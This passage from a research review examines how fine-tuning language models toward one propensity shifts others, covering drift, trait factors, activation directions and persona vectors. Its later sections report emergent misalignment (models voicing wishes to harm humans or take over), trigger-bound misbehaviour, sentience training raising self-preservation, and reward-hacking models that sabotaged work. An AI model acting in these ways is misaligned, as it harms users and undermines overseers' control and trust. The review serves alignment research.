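The drift forecast predicts the effect of cooperation training on sycophancy, for example, by averaging the effects on sycophancy of training towards everything else. It does not use the target of the training, yet it did almost twice as well as the human-based forecast. Much of the spillover therefore depends on which of a model's propensities tend to shift under any training, and human trait correlations do not measure that.

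The team measured drift a second way, by training three copies of each model on neutral datasets that targeted no propensity. The table compares the two measures for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Propensity | Neutral training | Average of runs with other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Caring about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

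The directions match, but the neutral runs moved the model much less. Across all propensities and models, the two measures correlated at 0.46. Some of what counts as drift may therefore come from training on answers that express any strong personality.

Qwen3.5-9B seems to have drifted back towards its base model. Across the 24 propensities, its drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. This figure is probably too high, because both quantities subtract the assistant's original score, so any error in that score shifts both in the same direction. When the team controlled for the original score, the correlation was still 0.72.

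*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers an explanation called elasticity. It compared versions of a model saved during fine-tuning and found that returning a later version to an earlier stage was easier than moving the earlier one forward. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), this happens because the original training text vastly outweighs the data developers use to turn a model into a well-behaved assistant. Models with more of this assistant training also lost its effects faster when trained on bad examples.

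Elasticity would explain why an assistant becomes less caring towards the user when trained to be, for example, more cautious about risk. But the faster losses occurred when training deliberately opposed the model's good behaviour, which most of the runs here did not do. Elasticity also can't explain drift in a base model, which has no assistant training to lose.

The drift may also come from the model that writes the training answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on neutral answers from three different models. With answers from Qwen3-8B, Llama's propensities shifted strongly towards Qwen's own (r = 0.90). The correlation was 0.71 with answers from GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 with answers from Nemotron, which was no better than chance. Claude wrote most of the answers in the main experiment, so some of the drift could be a shift towards Claude.

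In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found much less drift. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and other models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics, and measured how often the models chose answers typical of the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Most changes were too small to distinguish from zero until the models had trained on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (word fragments).

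Hunter and colleagues got clear shifts from far less text. Even if each answer was 500 tokens long, one pass through 50 answers would be only 25,000 tokens, the smallest amount that Vennemeyer and colleagues report on. But Hunter and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher, and their answers expressed strong personalities rather than solving equations. Their neutral runs, which are a fairer comparison, produced only small shifts. The largest shifts they report in Qwen were also outside the Dark Triad.

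Drift also depends on the training method. In the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, SFT produced the most drift, while two other methods produced almost none. One penalises the model for departing from its original answers, and the other, ORPO, combines imitating good answers with comparing good and bad ones. A company that wants fewer side effects may therefore gain more by changing the training method than by consulting a table of human correlations.

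### Which propensities change together

Drift affects every run, so Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average effect before looking for groups of propensities that rise and fall together. They applied factor analysis to 19 propensities, treating the 73 to 89 altered versions of each model like respondents in a personality survey.

Three factors explained about half of the variance. The names in the table are only shorthand.

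| Factor | Propensities and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk-taking 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
| Care | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| Honesty | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

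The factors were nearly the same in all three models. Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 for identical factors, was at least 0.92 for each, but rarely exceeded 0.58 in randomly shuffled data. The number of factors is less certain, since a standard test suggested four for Nemotron. When the test used only the SFT runs that raised a propensity, it supported one or two, so the three-factor pattern describes the prompting and training data combined.

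This pattern partly resembles the one in people. HEXACO also separates Honesty-Humility from Agreeableness, and people's cooperation is linked to both. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* describes Honesty-Humility as cooperating with someone you could exploit, and HEXACO Agreeableness as continuing to cooperate despite misgivings about the other person. In the models, cooperation groups with honesty. However, narcissism and power-seeking are close to the opposite of Honesty-Humility in people, while in the models they load mainly on a separate factor.

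Sycophancy and agreeableness also load mainly on different factors. It would be easy to conclude that they are unrelated, but the published table gives only each propensity's largest loading. The smaller ones matter, because the factors imply a correlation of

(product of loadings on grandiosity) + (product of loadings on care) + (product of loadings on honesty)

Suppose agreeableness has a small loading of 0.1 on grandiosity, sycophancy has one of 0.3 on care, and neither loads on honesty. The implied correlation is

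0.1 × 0.73 + 0.88 × 0.3 ≈ 0.34

If sycophancy instead loads −0.3 on care, the correlation is about −0.19. The table is therefore compatible with agreeableness and sycophancy either rising together or moving in opposite directions.

### Flattery and conflict avoidance

The HEXACO descriptions by Lee and Ashton contain two human routes to sycophancy: flattery for gain, which psychologists call ingratiation, and conflict avoidance.

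*How do Dark Triad traits predict workplace deviance?* (Tamura, 2026) surveyed 387 Japanese employees. Those who reported more ingratiation also scored higher on narcissism (r = 0.53), psychopathy (0.40) and Machiavellianism (0.33). All the answers came from one questionnaire session, which may have inflated the correlations. A study of job interviews, *Once an Impression Manager, Always an Impression Manager?*, found a correlation of −0.36 between Honesty-Humility and deceptive ingratiation.

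The link between agreeableness and conflict avoidance is weaker. Völker, Schlegel and Mortillaro (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management*, cite a meta-analysis in which people who avoid conflicts or give way in them were slightly more agreeable (correlations between 0.14 and 0.21). In their own study, 1,104 people chose how they would respond to 20 conflicts at work. Those who preferred to give way did not differ clearly in personality from those who preferred other strategies, but the agreeableness scale was very unreliable in two of the four samples.

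The models' sycophancy fits ingratiation better, because it rises and falls with narcissism and power-seeking. If this reading is right, there is little reason to expect more flattery from a model trained to be kind, and more reason to expect it from one trained to be self-important.

The grandiosity factor could have a less psychological explanation. Developers usually train assistants not to boast, seek power, claim to be sentient or flatter users. A fine-tuning run that weakens this training more than most would raise all of these behaviours together, without giving the model anything like a narcissistic personality. Subtracting the average drift doesn't remove this effect, because some runs change a model more than others. However, the same factor also appeared in the base model, which has less of this training to weaken.

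The ingratiation reading also seems to conflict with the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which warmer models affirmed more false beliefs, but flattering someone and accepting a false claim are different behaviours. The training answers also differed, as Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included validating language in theirs. Hunter and colleagues scored their reference answers on every other propensity, and removed or rewrote questions whose answers also differed too much on several of them. This should have made it harder for a model to pick up sycophancy from answers meant to teach agreeableness.

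### Where the human forecast went wrong

Claude's worst forecast was for cooperation training. It predicted that training a model to be cooperative would make it kinder, but agreeableness and caring about the user both fell by 0.52, punitiveness rose by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84. Across all the propensities, the forecast correlated at −0.44 with the results.

Drift may be responsible for much of this. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average training run aimed at something else lowered caring about the user by 0.99 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. If drift was similar in the other two models, cooperation training reduced care for the user less than most training did:

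−0.52 − (−0.99) = +0.47

Claude's prediction could then be right about the specific effect of cooperation but wrong about the total effect. A company cares about the total effect because its users will talk to the model as it is after training.

Human research gives another partial explanation. If cooperation correlates with honesty rather than kindness, cooperation training shouldn't raise agreeableness much, though it shouldn't lower it either. The models may also have learned to cooperate with whatever the user proposes, which would explain the rise in compliance with harmful requests, but nobody has tested this.

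Other failures came from effects that went only one way. The table shows some of the forecasts that Hunter and colleagues examined.

| Training towards | Effect on | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty-humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty-humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | About 0 | −2.2 |

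The first forecast is almost exactly right, but the reverse one fails. Correlation is symmetric, so the cosine formula gives the same forecast in both directions, while the effects of training can differ by direction.

The effects were just as lopsided for spitefulness. Training towards narcissism, power-seeking or acquiring resources barely changed spitefulness, although Claude predicted increases of 0.3 to 0.6. But training towards spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. The forecast correlated at 0.63 with the effects of spitefulness training and at −0.26 with the effects of other training on spitefulness.

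More generally, under SFT, spillover from trait B to trait A was a poor guide to spillover from A to B (ρ = 0.18). It was a much better guide under GRPO (ρ = 0.56), so the asymmetry depends partly on the training method. A developer worried about power-seeking therefore can't identify which harmless traits are risky to train just by training a model to seek power and seeing which of those traits rise.

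The certainty result shows that some large side effects have no obvious counterpart in personality research. Training a health chatbot to sound more certain could remove much of its warmth, and the human-based forecast would not have predicted this. The forecast was also close to useless for effects on self-preservation (−0.14) and on weighing probabilities (0.12), which have no close human equivalent in that research.

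The forecast did best at predicting effects on narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.71. Even for these outcomes, the predicted sizes need correcting, because among the larger forecasts the median observed effect was only 63% of the predicted one.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave 318 people questionnaires and tests of empathy, risk-taking, moral judgement and deception. They then fine-tuned language models on questionnaire items that described dark traits. Fine-tuning on as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on other tests to closely resemble that of people with those traits.

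This supports the idea that training a model towards one dark trait brings others with it. But other researchers have made models behave badly in many ways by training them on insecure code, which describes no personality. A general shift towards bad behaviour could therefore produce much of the same resemblance. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that training towards each dark trait brings the other tendencies that people with that trait have, and not the ones they lack.

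### The missing test of agreeableness

SFT made the base model more agreeable but not the two assistants, and it didn't increase the assistants' caring about the user either. The assistants were probably already so agreeable that training on another 50 agreeable answers had little effect. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on 3,667 answers and made them warmer. System prompts raised agreeableness in both assistants, and GRPO raised it in all three models, but neither method reliably has the same side effects as SFT.

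The one successful SFT run started from a model that had never been trained as an assistant, and the team ran it only once. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a company fine-tuned an existing assistant on warm answers.

The 24 propensities also don't include suggestibility. Sycophancy is the closest, but a model can flatter users more without accepting more false claims. The experiment did not separately measure the kinds of yielding that the human studies predict agreeableness will affect little or not at all. Testing these may not require new training, because researchers could put the extra questions to models that Hunter and colleagues have already trained, including the three that GRPO made more agreeable.

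## Trait directions inside models and explanations for shared movement

Behavioural tests can show that two propensities change together, but not why. Some researchers have looked for the reason in the model's activations. If agreeableness and sycophancy have similar trait directions, a change that increases one might also increase the other.

### Computing and comparing directions

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, use the standard formula:

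trait direction = average activations with a lot of the trait − average activations with little of it

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose they average (5, 3) when a model writes agreeable answers and (1, 0) when it writes disagreeable ones. The agreeableness direction is then (4, 3). If the same calculation for sycophancy gives (0, 5), the cosine between the two directions is

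(4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6

Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. If the agreeableness and sycophancy directions have a cosine of 0.6, moving the activations one unit along the agreeableness direction also moves them 0.6 units along the sycophancy direction. Directions at right angles have a cosine of 0, so moving the activations along one doesn't move them along the other.

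We can conclude that training for agreeableness would increase sycophancy only if we also assume that fine-tuning for agreeableness moves activations along the agreeableness direction and that movement along the sycophancy direction makes the model more sycophantic.

The cosine also depends on how researchers compute the directions. Suppose a model represents agreeableness and sycophancy on two perpendicular axes, and the traits correlate at 0.3 among the characters it plays. More agreeable characters are slightly more sycophantic on average, so subtracting the average for characters low in a trait from the average for those high in it gives directions proportional to (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1). Their cosine is 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55. A regression that finds the best predictor of each trait would give (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

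This may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Geng and colleagues found trait directions by subtracting averages, and the similarities between those directions matched people's impressions of which traits go together. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used regression on Llama 3.3 70B as it played 406 fictional characters, and their Big Five directions were roughly at right angles to each other. These directions detected traits well. Steering with them changed which questionnaire statements the model picked but had little effect on its open-ended answers.

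### Sycophancy and the HEXACO traits

Jain and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of contrasting prompts for sycophancy and for each of the six HEXACO traits. They tested four small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy direction was most similar to the extraversion direction and had little or no similarity to the directions for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality.

The sycophancy direction also resembled the direction for Honesty-Humility. This is the reverse of the human pattern, in which people low in Honesty-Humility are more likely to flatter. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, one facet of the trait, encourages sycophancy. The directions may also be similar because the prompts for different traits produced similar wording, so the researchers plan to make their examples more varied. A shared enthusiastic tone could likewise explain why the directions for extraversion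 and sycophancy are similar.

The same paper proposes five combinations of traits that might cause sycophancy, all of which include a facet of agreeableness. One combines flexibility and sentimentality with a lack of curiosity, and should make a model agree more with emotional statements. This prediction would fit the extra errors that warm models made when users were sad. The results are preliminary, and the researchers had not yet steered a model to test any of the combinations.

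### Different directions with the same effect

A small cosine between two directions doesn't guarantee separate effects either. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B towards five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference to the user. Yap found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The steered model worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help.

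The five directions were almost at right angles, with no cosine above 0.09, yet all of them made the model ask the user for help less often, even the deference direction, which should have had the opposite effect. Yap concludes that all five mainly change the model's tendency to act independently rather than defer to the user.

The evidence for this is better for some traits than for others. Steering towards autonomy, tool use or deference increased the number of searches and other actions, so the model did more on its own. Steering towards persistence or risk-taking may have mostly stopped it from acting. Yap scored a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a model that did nothing also counted as autonomous. In one risk-taking condition, the model used no tools in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. Most of the cosines between trait directions are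 also hard to interpret because the directions come from different layers of the network.

The tool-use and risk-taking directions came from the same layer, which makes comparing them fairer. They predicted their traits about equally well (R² of 0.79 and 0.80), but only the tool-use direction made the model take more actions, so a direction can predict a trait well without controlling it.

### Persona vectors and their side effects

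The best-known trait directions are persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025. They cover traits such as "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), adding one of these vectors produces the corresponding behaviour, and training data, system prompts and examples can all move a model along the same vector. These effects are much stronger evidence than cosine similarity because they connect the direction with both training and behaviour.

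Persona vectors can still affect more than their intended trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examines a method for keeping an unwanted trait out of a model. Developers add the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait, and remove the vector afterwards. The researchers trained three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy, with and without this steering. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

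| Model | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, strongest steering | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% | 4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% | 6% | 48% | 48% |

Steering with the hallucination vector reduced compliance far more than it reduced hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above. The models' general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the effect. Steering with the sycophancy vector caused smaller changes, and the results differed between safety tests. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, the HarmBench result stayed the same while compliance on a second test rose from 42% to 59%.

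Without steering, training on sycophantic answers made all three models strongly sycophantic, but they complied with harmful requests much less often than the models trained on hallucinations. This matters for the human forecast because it means sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests don't have to rise by similar amounts. But Tang and colleagues didn't measure the original models' compliance, so we can't tell whether the sycophancy training increased it. Each figure also comes from a single run.

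### How fine-tuning moves activations

In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues examined how fine-tuning changes activations. They trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different propensity, and gave every copy the same 50 neutral prompts. They subtracted the original model's average activations from each copy's to get a fine-tuning direction. This direction comes from two models processing the same text, unlike a trait direction, which comes from one model processing two kinds of text.

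All 276 pairs of fine-tuning directions had positive cosines, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The main reason was a shared shift that accounted for about 52% of each direction's length. If the remaining parts of two directions were unrelated, their cosine would be about

0.52² ≈ 0.27

If the remaining parts were exactly opposite, the cosine would be

0.27 − (1 − 0.27) = −0.46

The shared shift is therefore too small to hide exact opposites, and no pair came close to that figure. After Hunter and colleagues removed the shared shift, propensities that behaved as opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, had directions no more opposed than those of random pairs (p = 0.68). Only one of the six behavioural factors in this version of the experiment, empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

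This result undermines the assumption that training a model towards a trait simply moves it along a line with the trait's opposite at the other end. It doesn't show that a caring model and a greedy one are alike inside, because neutral prompts may not bring out their differences.

### Two cases that an explanation must fit

Geometry alone doesn't explain why propensities change together. Two surprising results from fine-tuning help to separate the possible explanations.

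In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. According to Marks and colleagues, the models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. The broad misbehaviour doesn't appear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. When a model learns to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, it is misaligned only when the trigger is present.

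The other case concerns consciousness. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues found that models induced to claim sentience also made related claims about themselves. Hunter and colleagues found that SFT on claims of sentience increased self-preservation in all three of their models, by an average of 1.10. Personality surveys can't predict this, because people don't differ in whether they claim to be sentient.

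The table lists four explanations and what each would imply for warmth training.

| Explanation | When a warmer model should also become more sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Persona selection: training favours characters who would give the example answers | When a flatterer would be especially likely to give the warm answers |
| Style cues: the model learns incidental features of the examples | When the warm answers contain phrases that go with agreement |
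| Loss of earlier training: new training weakens what developers taught before | When earlier training had reduced sycophancy, whatever the new examples teach |
| Reward: reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score | When higher-scoring answers are also more sycophantic |

### Persona selection

Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give a particular answer to a particular prompt. Training on that answer should make the assistant more like that character. In terms of probability,

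new odds of a character = old odds × (chance that this character gives the answer / chance that the usual assistant does)

Suppose the odds that the character is a malicious programmer rather than the usual assistant start at 1 to 99, and that the malicious programmer is ten times as likely to write insecure code without being asked. After one example of such code, the odds are 10 to 99. After two, they are 100 to 99, or about even. But if the user asks for insecure code, both characters will probably write it, so the odds hardly change. This example shows why changing only the prompt could prevent emergent misalignment, though real fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation.

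Claims of sentience fit this explanation too, since fictional machines that claim to be conscious often don't want to be switched off. As evidence from inside models, Marks and colleagues cite Wang's team, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Emergent misalignment increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it.

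If persona selection is right, a forecaster should study how text portrays characters, including through false stereotypes, rather than how traits correlate in real people. The details of the warm answers would also matter, because a doctor who gently corrects a patient is a different character from a friend who says whatever people want to hear.

Persona selection also needn't have equal effects in both directions. For example, a model might have 1,000 characters to select from, of whom 100 are power-seeking and 10 are spiteful, including 8 who are both. Selecting a spiteful character raises the chance of power-seeking from 10% to 80%, while selecting a power-seeking one raises the chance of spitefulness only from 1% to 8%. The unequal effects of spitefulness training are therefore compatible with persona selection, even though they contradict a forecast based on symmetric correlations.

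Differences between training methods are harder to explain. If SFT and GRPO both select a character with the target trait, their side effects should be similar, but the correlation between them was only 0.42. The two methods could be reinforcing different answers, which suggest different characters. This explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how easy it is to find a character that fits after seeing the result.

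A better test is to forecast results. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 one of eight theories at a time, including persona selection, style cues and the geometry of trait directions, and had it forecast the spillover from SFT. The forecasts correlated with the actual spillover at between 0.21 and 0.35, and no theory was clearly better than having none. The test depends on how well Claude applied each theory, but none yet seems precise enough to improve on its forecasts without a theory. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how complete their explanation is.

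### Style cues

Hunter and colleagues cite a finding by Murray's team that incidental patterns in training data, such as a link between formatting and content, cause surprising behaviour in finished models. The validating phrases in the warm answers in Ibrahim and colleagues' study could be one such pattern.

If this explanation is right, side effects should depend on who wrote the training examples. Some evidence supports this. When Llama was trained on neutral answers written by another model, its propensities shifted towards that model's. The trigger experiment also shows that a model can tie broad misbehaviour to an arbitrary cue.

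Style cues explain small shifts in tone and agreement more convincingly than they explain emergent misalignment. Nothing about the style of insecure code obviously leads to threats against humanity, and the same code has different effects depending on whether the user asked for it. To test the style explanation on warmth training, researchers could keep the empathy in the training answers but vary the phrases that express it. If sycophancy rises only with certain phrases, the character's kindness is probably not responsible.

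### Loss of earlier training

Hunter and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi's team, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless, although a few deliberately harmful examples weakened it more. The result with harmless data is consistent with Qwen3.5-9B's drift towards its base model.

Loss of earlier training doesn't explain emergent misalignment well. Training on insecure code should weaken earlier training whether or not the user asks for the code, but the broad misbehaviour depends on the request. The rise in self-preservation is also hard to explain this way, because it occurred in the base model too. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, training on hallucinations left the models far more compliant with harmful requests than training on sycophancy did. The content of the new examples clearly matters, so loss of earlier training can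 be only part of the explanation.

### Reward and selection

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards if the trait tends to appear in high-scoring answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. For a fixed set of possible answers,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with (new probability / old probability)

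Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a prompt. From coldest to warmest, their flattery scores are 30, 50, 40 and 60, an average of 45. Training for warmth changes their probabilities from 25% each to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average flattery score becomes

0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 49

Flattery has risen by 4 points although only warmth earned a reward. If the warmer answers had been less flattering, flattery would have fallen. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed under GRPO.

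The relevant correlation is between traits in the model's answers, not in people. This correlation is the same whether the developer rewards warmth or sycophancy, which may be why side effects were more symmetric under GRPO than under SFT. Before training, a developer could sample several answers to each prompt and check whether the warmer ones are also more sycophantic. This check would become less reliable as training changed the answers, and it might not predict behaviour on very different prompts.

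Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may favour general strategies, because working out what the grader rewards can earn rewards on every task, while a trick specific to one task earns them only there. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes this reward-seeking more likely to become the dominant strategy, even if it starts out rare.

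The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them the preferences of their grader and of another authority, such as users. Apollo Research reports that reward-seeking can increase during training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find the effect. This was a small project on a different model, so it limits how far the original finding generalises but does not refute it.

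Reward cannot explain the original emergent misalignment result or the self-preservation result, because both came from SFT. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a reinforcement learning version of emergent misalignment, in which MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic trained models in real coding environments. Models that learned to cheat for reward also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious actors. Prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour. Since cheating still earns a reward under such prompts, the reward alone can't explain why the misbehaviour spread. Persona selection can explain it, because cheating with permission is weak evidence that a character is dishonest.

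Reward is a better explanation for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because that update rewarded answers that users liked. It can't explain the extra errors of the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, because those models received no reward. The main candidate explanations for those errors are still persona selection and style cues, along with some loss of earlier training.
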